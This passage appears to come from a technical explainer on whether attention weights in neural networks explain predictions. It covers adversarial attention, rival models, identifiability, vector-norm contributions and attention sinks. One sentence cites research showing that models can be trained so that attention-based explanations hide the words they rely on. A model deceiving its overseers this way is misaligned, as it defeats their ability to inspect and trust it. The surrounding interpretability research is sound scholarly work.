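The clearest exception was the positive cases in the diabetes notes, where shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace again attribute this to the few words that reliably indicate the disease, since the prediction drops when the weight moves off them. Shuffling had less effect on negative cases, presumably because few words in a note are evidence that a patient does *not* have diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to another exception in the same results, where shuffling had much more effect on question answering over CNN articles, the most open-ended of the tasks.

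### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles show what usually happens. Jain and Wallace's second test looked for the worst case, which they called adversarial attention: weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own while leaving its prediction practically unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

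$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac12\sum_t\alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\frac12\sum_t\beta_t\ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t},\qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}$$

Identical weights have a divergence of 0. If α and β put weight on entirely different words, m is half of α wherever α is above zero, and half of β wherever β is. Every logarithm is then ln 2, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for a text of any length. If two sets of weights agree except for a share *s* of the total, which they place on entirely different words, the divergence is 0.69 × *s*. Moving half of the weight to words that had none therefore gives a divergence of about 0.35.

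For each text, the search looks for several alternative sets of weights at once, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾. Writing α̂ for the model's own weights, it tries to maximise

$$\sum_{i}\text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)})$$

while keeping the change in output within a tolerance. The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the model's own weights and the second pushes them away from one another. The tolerance was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are many possible answers and small changes to each can add up.

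For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the adversarial weights shifted attention from "waste" to "was", and the classifier still returned 0.01. A person who saw only the second heatmap might conclude that "was" made the review negative. Positive diabetes cases were again the exception, with low divergences. Jain and Wallace had thought that highly concentrated weights might be harder to replace, but they found only a weak tendency.

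A fixed tolerance makes the search easier when the classifier is already confident. The classifier computes a score that can be any number, then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6 and 0.02 to −3.9, so any weights that give a score below −3.9 pass the test. For a review at 0.50, the score could move by only 0.04 in either direction. The "waste" review is therefore a fairly easy case, but the tolerance can't explain the shuffling results, which didn't use one.

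### Why many sets of weights fit one answer

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three positions have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) give

$$0.5\,(1,0)+0.5\,(0,1)+0\,(0.5,0.5)=(0.5,0.5)$$

and weights of (0, 0, 1) also give (0.5, 0.5). The two sets have no position in common, so their divergence is at the ceiling, yet nothing later in the network could tell them apart. Softmax never produces exact zeros, but that hardly matters. Weights of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) give the same output too.

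The weights in the film-review classifier can vary even more, because the weighted sum of the vectors doesn't need to stay the same. The classifier's last step turns that sum into a single score, and because this step is linear, scoring each word's vector first and then taking the weighted average of the scores gives the same result. A review of average length has 179 such scores, and any weights that keep their average the same also keep the verdict the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter say it is no surprise, with so much freedom, that Jain and Wallace found very different weights that give the same answer.

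Freedom alone doesn't explain why *random* shuffles did so little, though. If "waste" had a score of −5 and the other words had scores around 0, moving the weight off "waste" would change the verdict. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that the vectors in these networks are too similar. When vectors are alike, their weighted sum is much the same whatever the weights are. The researchers measured similarity by averaging the cosines between each word's vector and the text's average vector. This measure, which they call conicity, is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. In recurrent networks it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the task, while for vectors pointing in random directions it was only 0.08 for film reviews and 0.02 for the diabetes notes.

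Mohankumar and colleagues then trained recurrent networks with a penalty for high conicity. On the film reviews, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. They report that shuffling the weights does affect these networks' predictions, and that the weights agree better with gradients. So the effect of shuffling depends on the vectors as well as the attention layer, and training can change the vectors with little loss of accuracy.

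### When a transformer's weights are not unique

The example with three positions generalises to transformers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. If the value vectors have length d, the output for one query is d numbers, which give d equations for the weights. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds one more. Once a text has more than d + 1 positions, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. In BERT, d is 64, so this happens in every head for any passage of 66 tokens or more.

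With vectors of length 2, the guarantee requires at least four positions. The example above works with three only because its third vector lies exactly halfway between the other two. If the three vectors form a triangle, each point inside it is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way, whereas with four corners there are generally many ways.

The alternative weights also can't be negative. Brunner and colleagues observe that softmax weights are always above zero, so they can always be changed slightly in a direction that leaves the output the same. In the example, this direction is (1, 1, −2), because (1, 0) + (0, 1) − 2 × (0.5, 0.5) is zero. But the proof guarantees only a small change, because the change must stop when any weight reaches zero. That may happen almost at once if the head puts nearly all its weight on one position. The theorem therefore shows that a transformer's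 weights are not unique for long texts, but not whether *very different* weights would give the same output. Jain and Wallace answered that question by search, but only for their own networks.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that Brunner and colleagues had left out half of the attention step, in which a head must produce its weights from queries and keys. If these have length 64, the table of scores that goes into softmax has a rank of at most 64, meaning every row is a combination of the same 64 rows or fewer. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and built 1,000 alternative weight tables for each, using Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative would have needed a score table of higher rank than the head could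 produce.

However, they built these tables from random combinations, so a deliberate search might still find alternatives within the limit. They accept that ordinary attention weights can still be non-unique, and propose changing the architecture so that value vectors have 512 numbers instead of 64, which gives enough equations to determine the weights for much longer texts. In practice this worked up to about 380 tokens and did not reduce accuracy. With keys of length 64, the modified model classified 87.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the standard one.

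### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which leaves the model unchanged. They split a head's weights into a component that has no effect on the output and a remainder, which they call effective attention. In the example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) differ only along the direction (1, 1, −2). Removing the component in that direction from either leaves (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which still gives the output (0.5, 0.5). For BERT, raw and effective attention are identical in texts shorter than 64 tokens and become less correlated as texts get longer. In the middle layers, BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the token that separates two passages, but this peak disappears in effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, also found that raw and effective attention lead to different interpretations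 of BERT, and recommended using effective attention.

Effective attention can contain negative numbers, which are hard to read as shares. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) introduced a variant called efficient attention, whose weights always sum to 1. These weights can also be negative, although Naim and Asher argued that they can't. With the three value vectors above, attention weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.82, −0.15, 0.33).

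Naim and Asher also argued that their method answers Jain and Wallace's objection, since different weights that give the same output share the same efficient attention. This is true when the weights give the same weighted sum, but adversarial weights only have to give the same prediction, and many different weighted sums can do that. Naim and Asher tested the method on the recurrent classifiers from the earlier studies, not on transformers, though they expect the results to carry over.

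Another problem with both methods is that they don't show where a head got its output from in a particular run, whereas the raw weights do. In the example, a head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) took nothing from the third position, but effective attention assigns that position a third of the weight. Effective attention describes what all the sets of weights that give the same output have in common, which is useful for comparing heads or models.

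### Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. In the original network, an attention component computes them from the words' vectors, and training adjusts all these parts together. Jain and Wallace removed this dependence by setting the weights directly. They also searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, so the weights for one review were unrelated to those for the next. No network had produced these weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a real rival explanation requires a rival *model*, a single network that makes nearly the same predictions on the whole dataset but computes different weights.

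Their second objection is that people use attention weights as *an* explanation of a prediction, and the existence of another explanation does not make the first false. If someone paid for lunch with two five-pound notes, that account is still true even though a ten-pound note would also have covered it. In the same way, a head that used weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) really did build its output from the first two positions.

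This seems right, but it supports only a modest reading of the heatmap. The ten-pound note does show that lunch didn't *depend* on having two fives. Most heatmaps are meant as claims about influence, and the shuffling and adversarial results show that the verdict often doesn't depend on where the weight goes. It may still depend heavily on the word "waste", even if the weight can move to "was" without changing the verdict. The vector at "was" may carry the same verdict only because the network has already read "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights tended to move to another occurrence of the correct word. One of the short stories reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and it matters little which "garden" the network uses to answer where Sandra is.

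### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent classifiers with the same design as Jain and Wallace's. To check first whether the tasks needed attention at all, they retrained each network with its attention weights fixed to be equal for every word. They measured performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. On AG News, where the task is to tell business stories from world news, the network scored 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On the diabetes notes, the scores were 0.706 and 0.775.

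They concluded that AG News and the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts (0.934 and 0.942) are poor test cases and dropped them, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This precaution seems sensible, but the test shows only that a network can learn to do without attention when it is trained with uniform weights. A network trained in the ordinary way may still use the weights it has learned.

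The second test measures how much attention weights vary anyway. Networks with the same design and training data end up with somewhat different weights if training starts from different random numbers, so a difference between the original weights and adversarial ones is meaningful only if it exceeds this ordinary variation. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks per task. The weights were surprisingly stable on short sentences from film reviews (SST) but varied a great deal on negative diabetes cases. Jain and Wallace's very different weights for the negative diabetes cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

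### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the attention weights from one network on a simpler one that processes each word separately, like the "average" encoder in the correlation study. These weights stayed fixed during training and testing. If attention weights are arbitrary, they should not help the simpler model. The table gives its F1 scores with different weights.

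| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own, learned in training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In all four tasks, the simple model did better with the recurrent network's weights than with the weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the recurrent network's weights pick out informative words. It may slightly overstate how well they do so, because the recurrent network processes the whole text before it computes its weights. If it has already classified a review as positive and puts its weight on the positive words, the weights also pass on some of that classification.

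The adversarial weights came from the rival models described below. On IMDb they reduced the simple model's score to 0.700, well below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights. They did not hurt the score on Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute anemia in hospital notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that a large majority of the Anemia cases are positive and that these tend to contain a handful of indicative words, which makes the original weights hard to replace. The adversarial weights were also closer to the original ones on this task than on the others.

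Wiegreffe and Pinter take the low scores in the bottom row as a sign that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations. But the adversarial network whose weights produced the 0.700 had its own F1 score of 0.905. Its weights worked very well with its own vectors but badly with vectors for single words. A recurrent network can move information about "waste" to the position of "was" and then put its weight there. The weights would then accurately show where that network got its answer, but they would be useless to a model that sees only the word "was". The test shows whether weights fall on informative *words*, and weights could fail it either because they are arbitrary or because the information has moved.

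### Training a rival model

The fourth test meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's own demand for a rival model. They trained a second network to make the same predictions as the first with different weights, by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here *a* is the adversarial network and *b* the original one. TVD is the change in predictions, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The adversarial network uses a single set of parameters for the whole dataset, so its attention weights can't be chosen separately for each text. For each task, the table shows the adversary with the best F1 score among those whose average divergence from the original was at least 0.4.

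| Task | F1, original network | F1, adversary | Change in predictions (TVD) | Divergence of weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Moving 58 to 74% of the weight to words that previously had none would produce divergences this large. By comparison, copies that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained only to match the predictions, with no reward for different weights, diverged by 0.04 to 0.10.

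Increasing the divergence further lowered scores much more on some tasks than on others. On IMDb, an adversary with a divergence of 0.615 still scored 0.905. On the diabetes notes, one with a divergence of 0.646 dropped to 0.690, which is worse than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that Jain and Wallace's separate searches for each text had reached greater divergences with smaller changes in the predictions, and call the earlier result "a considerable exaggeration". That criticism is fair, but Wiegreffe and Pinter had asked for a rival model and found one in all four tasks, so the objection that nobody had produced such weights no longer holds for these networks.

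### A single score for faithfulness

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned this fourth test into a single number, which they call AtteFa. They train an adversary in much the same way, but first rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1, so that there is no λ to choose. The score is then

$$\text{AtteFa}=\min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\,1\right)$$

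This TVD counts only one of the two output probabilities, so it cannot exceed 0.5. A score near 0 means the adversary's weights were very different but gave almost the same predictions. On IMDb, a recurrent network's adversary changed the predictions by 0.038 at a divergence of 0.691, for a score of about 0.08. Across six real datasets, the recurrent networks scored between 0.01 and 0.12, and networks that process each word separately scored between 0.19 and 0.44.

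Amini and Kosseim also made artificial texts in which a known number of words carried sentiment and the rest were the word "something". With a single informative word per text, the network that kept words separate scored 0.82. When every word was informative, it scored almost 0, because the weight could go on any word. This supports Jain and Wallace's explanation of the diabetes exception, since weights are hard to replace if only a few words matter. But the recurrent network, which could copy the information to other positions, scored just 0.03 even with a single informative word. This suggests that contextualisation alone can stop the weights from being unique.

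Scores in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret. With 5 or 10 informative words per text, the network without context scored about 0.5. Its adversaries had F1 scores of 0 or 0.66, roughly what one gets by giving every text the same label. An adversary that outputs 0.5 for every text will differ by about 0.5 from an original whose outputs are close to 0 or 1, which gives a TVD of about 0.25 and a score of about 0.5. So a score near 0.5 may only mean that the adversary failed to match the original's predictions. The method is also limited to tasks with two answers and to a single head, and Amini and Kosseim did not test it on transformers. They doubt that it would work properly with several heads, since an adversary could swap the roles of two heads and count as very different.

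### Rival models among transformers

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found rival models among small transformers without training any adversaries. The transformers had to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, such as "[()]". The textbook method is to keep a stack of the brackets that are still open, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this, with large weights on the last unmatched opening bracket.

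Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this pattern. Under some simplifying assumptions about the first layer, it needs balance, meaning that the two brackets in a closed pair make contributions to the second layer that cancel out, because a closed pair doesn't affect what may come next. Very many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention. The two-layer transformers they trained in the ordinary way reached at least 97% accuracy, and their heatmaps typically did not match the stack pattern.

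Bracket strings are a toy problem, and a language model trained on real text may have much less freedom. But these transformers computed their own weights, so the complaint about free-standing numbers doesn't apply. The weights also had some meaning, since models whose attention was closer to balanced did better on new strings, and training models to be more balanced helped them with longer ones. Seeing this, however, requires knowing the balance condition, which a heatmap can't show because it involves the vectors as well as the weights.

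In all these cases, the weights are at least on positions that the model used. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) showed that models can also rely on words that receive almost no attention weight.

### What each side conceded

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their adversarial weights might be unlikely, given the attention component the network had learned. This is most of Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection. They also accepted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They would want the model to highlight all of them, but allowed that others might accept one sufficient explanation. They limited their conclusions to a handful of attention designs, mainly with recurrent encoders.

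Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation study convincing. They confirmed that adversarial weights exist for recurrent networks in some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model links its inputs to its outputs. They also agreed that uniqueness is reasonable to require if the aim is to understand how the whole model gets from inputs to predictions. By this standard, if a network can reach the same prediction with several very different sets of weights, studying the weights does not reveal how it does so. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a later summary for a general audience, they wrote that alternative weights are less common than others had claimed, that the answer depends on the task and dataset, and that "we really can't say with certainty" what attention weights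 reveal about models in general.

Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Jain and Wallace want evidence that the weights matter before anyone presents a heatmap as the reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter think the evidence against attention was too weak to rule it out as an explanation, and they offer tests people can run on their own models. In practice, both positions require testing each model before treating its heatmap as a faithful explanation.

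## Why can a word with a large weight contribute little?

The arguments about gradients and adversarial weights were about whether attention weights explain a prediction, but the weights can also mislead about the output of a single head. A head multiplies each word's weight by that word's vector and sums the results, so a word with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its vector is tiny.

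### A weight multiplies a vector

For the query from "slept" in "the cat slept", the head multiplies each value vector by its weight, and one more matrix then transforms the sum. That last matrix is linear, so applying it to each value first gives the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore write a head's output at position i as

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

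Here x_j is the vector at position j, W_V and b_V produce its value, and W_O is the final matrix. Position j contributes the vector α_ij f(x_j), and Kobayashi and colleagues use the length of this vector as the size of the contribution. Suppose the transformed vectors in the example have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1:

| Position | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
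| cat | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| slept | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| the | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

"Cat" would be the darkest cell in a heatmap, but it contributes least, and "slept" contributes about seven times as much.

The lengths in BERT usually vary less than this. Within a head, their standard deviation is on average 22% of their mean, whereas weights can range from almost 0 to almost 1. If two ordinary words have very different weights, the one with the larger weight probably contributes more. The exceptions are a few kinds of token that happen to receive a lot of weight.

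### Separator tokens and common words

BERT places a separator token at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that many heads put most of their weight on this token, and that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head does this when it has nothing useful to add, and called the behavior a "no-op", programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing. But they could not explain how a head can put so much weight on a token and still get little information from it.

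Kobayashi and colleagues answered this using the same 992 Wikipedia passages. For each type of token, they calculated the rank correlation between the weight it received and the length of its transformed vector.

| Token | Rank correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Special token at the start of the text | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

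The more weight a head puts on the separator, the shorter the separator's vector tends to be, so its contribution stays small. This is good evidence for the no-op interpretation. Measuring vector lengths also works for short texts, unlike Brunner and colleagues' effective attention.

In BERT, rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's frequency is hardly related to its attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words such as "the" by giving them shorter vectors, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show.

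### Better word alignments

To check weights and contributions against human judgement, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times. They matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, and separately with the one that had the longest contribution, then compared both sets of matches with reference alignments.

| Method | Alignment error rate (lower is better) |
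|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.5 |
| Contributions, average over layers | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 29.8 |
| Contributions, best layer | 25.0 |
| fast_align, a dedicated alignment program | 28.4 |
| GIZA++, another such program | 21.0 |

Much of the improvement came from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which often had a large weight but a short vector. The best layer could also be found without the reference alignments, because its contributions were the longest on average.

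However, that shortcut depends on matching the German word with the English word the network has just read, as these figures do. Matching it with the word the network is about to produce gives the layer with the longest contributions an error rate of 83.0, and the best layer reaches only 41.4 (47.7 with weights). The test also measures agreement with people, so it shows that contributions are more plausible than weights as alignments, but not that they explain the translation more faithfully.

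### Counting the residual connection

A head's output is itself only an addition to a vector that is already there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to include the residual connection and layer normalisation, which rescales the sum. They split each new vector into a part that comes from other positions and a part that comes from the same position, then calculated

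$$\text{mixing ratio}=\frac{\text{length of the part from other positions}}{\text{sum of the lengths of both parts}}$$

The table gives the average for BERT and for RoBERTa, a similar model with a different training recipe.

| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
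| Also layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

At each layer, a position in BERT mostly keeps what it already had, even though nearly all of its attention weight is on the rest of the text. This is because the attention output is much shorter than the vector it is added to. The share taken from the rest of the text is higher at masked positions, at 19 to 30% in the middle and later layers, which makes sense because BERT has to fill in a hidden word there and has no original word to preserve. The share also varies with model size, from 37% in a tiny version of BERT to 15% in a large one.

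The calculation doesn't show that context accounts for only a fifth of BERT's predictions, because small additions can accumulate over twelve layers and a short vector can still change a prediction. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks.

### What vector length misses

A long contribution has no effect if nothing later in the model is affected by its direction. Suppose the next step uses only the first number in a vector. A contribution of (0, 5) then changes nothing, while (0.3, 0) has an effect, though it is much shorter. This is why the formula for LIME in the one-layer classifier included the final step's weights as well as the values.

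Contributions from different positions can also cancel. If three positions contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), their lengths are 3, 3 and 1, but the first two cancel, so the sum equals the third position's contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues add up a position's contributions from all heads before measuring the length, so their method accounts for cancellation between heads but not between positions.

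Cancellation can also happen many layers later. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced enormous values that appear in a few entries of certain tokens' vectors, most often the first token's. Llama 2 7B has 64 steps, counting attention steps and feed-forward networks separately. The fourth step adds these values, the residual connection carries them forward, and the 62nd adds nearly equal values with the opposite sign. Between those steps, the values account for most of the vector's length and help the first token attract attention weight.

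### Attention sinks

BERT's separator was an early example of an attention sink, a position with a lot of weight but little content, and in 2019 other researchers described "null attention" on the first token. The name "attention sink" comes from 2023 work by Xiao and colleagues on very long conversations. A model can save memory by storing keys and values for only the most recent tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the model's performance collapsed once the first few tokens were no longer stored, even though those tokens usually meant very little.

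Deleting a position that contributes almost nothing can still change the output a lot, because its weight goes to the other positions. In the example, "cat" contributes only 0.07, but deleting it raises the weights of the other two words to 0.731 and 0.269, and the contribution of "slept" rises from 0.49 to 1.46. A deletion test can therefore rate a sink as very important when its own content hardly matters.

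Sinks take up a remarkable amount of the weight in language models:

- Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token in a typical prompt.
- Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured an average of 46.7% in a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one of its layers.
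- Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads passed this threshold on short texts.

Gu and colleagues also fed the models random tokens. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of heads still had a sink, so the weight doesn't depend on the first token being relevant to the text.

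The first token is a natural place for a sink because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can therefore use the first one, while the first token receives nothing from the others. Its vector is thus the same whatever follows. Which token comes first also matters little. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary developed the enormous values when placed first. Normalisation then turns these tokens into nearly the same vector, so a head can learn one reliable key to match. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that this key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, while the first token's value vector is much shorter than the rest.

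Leaving the first token out of a heatmap and rescaling the remaining weights makes the heatmap easier to read, but it can make a head that is doing little look active. If a head puts 95% of its weight on the first token and 4% on "waste", the rescaled heatmap shows 80% on "waste".

### Why models form sinks

One explanation is that sinks are a by-product of softmax. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 but doesn't fix their total, and no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. They concluded that softmax is at least partly responsible. It may not be the only cause, because *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state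 and has no softmax attention. But Mamba doesn't compute attention weights, so that result depends on weights the researchers derived from its equations.

A second explanation is that the surplus weight lets a head do nothing. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax models need sinks for some tasks where they must respond only to a trigger.

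Barbero and colleagues think this serves a larger purpose: keeping the tokens' vectors distinct. Each attention step averages vectors from different positions, and with enough averaging the vectors become too similar to be useful. A head that uses the first token as a sink, putting most of its weight there, mixes in less from the others. The researchers prove an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The limit adds up products of attention weights along every route between the two, and weight on a sink makes those products smaller. They also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the special token at the start. This fits the theory, but Gemma learned to rely on that token, so removing it may disturb the model in other ways.

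The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. The wider evidence is mixed. Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of the five model families they examined. In 7-billion-parameter models trained by Sun and colleagues, sinks appeared in 42 to 46% of heads whether the maximum text length was 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. When they trained a model to predict only tokens with at least 1,024 others before them, the figure fell to 13%. They suggest that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

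These explanations can fit together. Softmax can create a need for somewhere to put unused weight, individual heads can use that place to do nothing, and many idle heads together would slow the mixing. The explanations differ on which of these effects training rewards, and the results on text length are some evidence against slower mixing as the main one.

### Models without sinks

If heads use sinks to do nothing, giving them another way to do it should make the sinks disappear. Qiu and colleagues tested this with gated attention. After a head computes its weighted sum, the model multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1, which it calculates from the current token. If these numbers are close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. They compared several kinds of gate in their 15-billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts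 text, so lower is better.

| Gate on the attention output | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate number for every entry of every head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same numbers for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Fixed numbers that ignore the current token | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Numbers that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

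The sinks almost vanished only when each head had its own gate that could close and that depended on the current token. This is the strongest evidence for the second explanation. These models still use softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1, so softmax alone is not enough to produce strong sinks.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on 100 billion tokens. Gating reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to 4.5%, while fixed gates left it above 40%. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that gating prevents attention from concentrating on the first token during training, and attributes part of this to weaker gradients through that token's value.

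Removing sinks doesn't seem to harm performance. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, perplexity hardly changed, going from 10.1 to 10.0. In Qiu and colleagues' model, gating raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8, and gated models beat ungated ones with at least as many extra parameters. But removing the sink may not explain all of this gain, because a gate can improve perplexity while leaving most of the sink in place, as the last two rows of the table show. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra nonlinearity, which lets the model compute more complicated functions.

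Gating helped most clearly on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues trained smaller models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 without further training. On a long-text test at the new limit, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Before the extension, the two scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5), so sinks may do little harm at the lengths a model has trained on.

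OpenAI's gpt-oss models use another approach, which *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes as serving the same purpose. Each head learns an extra score that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token. If this score were 3 in "the cat slept", the weights of the three words would fall to 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, which add up to 0.356. The remaining 0.644 would add nothing to the head's output. However, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the main sink in some heads when the same method was tried, so the final design does not use it.

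Attention weights in a gated model still don't show how much each word contributes, although the heatmap looks cleaner because the first token no longer dominates it. Gate values in Qiu and colleagues' best model averaged 0.116, so most of what the heads collected never reached the residual connection. When a head's gate is closed, its weights may form a sensible-looking pattern but have no effect. Calculating a word's contribution requires multiplying its weight by the gate as well as by the value vector.

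### Sinks that do carry something

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats a lack of information as part of what makes a token a sink. Some researchers have recently questioned this. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that read both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds information about the whole input and affects what the model writes.

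Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat these much like words, appear to have both kinds of sink. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others had vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same thing to every patch. Both kinds produce the same vertical stripe in a heatmap. Setting the value to zero made little difference for the first kind and a large difference for the second. Removing attention to the sink was disruptive for both, as in the "cat" example. For the second kind, however, swapping in the sink's value from another image changed much less than inserting an ordinary value, so what these sinks add may carry little information about the particular image.

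In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced the sinks with short vectors from 0.25 per image to none, but increased those with ordinary vectors from 0.09 to 3.80. Classification accuracy was almost the same, at 60.2% without the gate and 61.0% with it.

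## Can weights be combined across layers to trace an output back to the input words?

Multiplying each weight by its value vector shows what a head takes from a position, but the vector at that position may already contain information from many words. Explaining an output in terms of the input words therefore requires tracing information back through every layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two simple ways to do this using only the weights. Both rely on assumptions that don't hold in real models, so later methods also use value vectors, gradients and the output.

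### How much of a word stays at its own position

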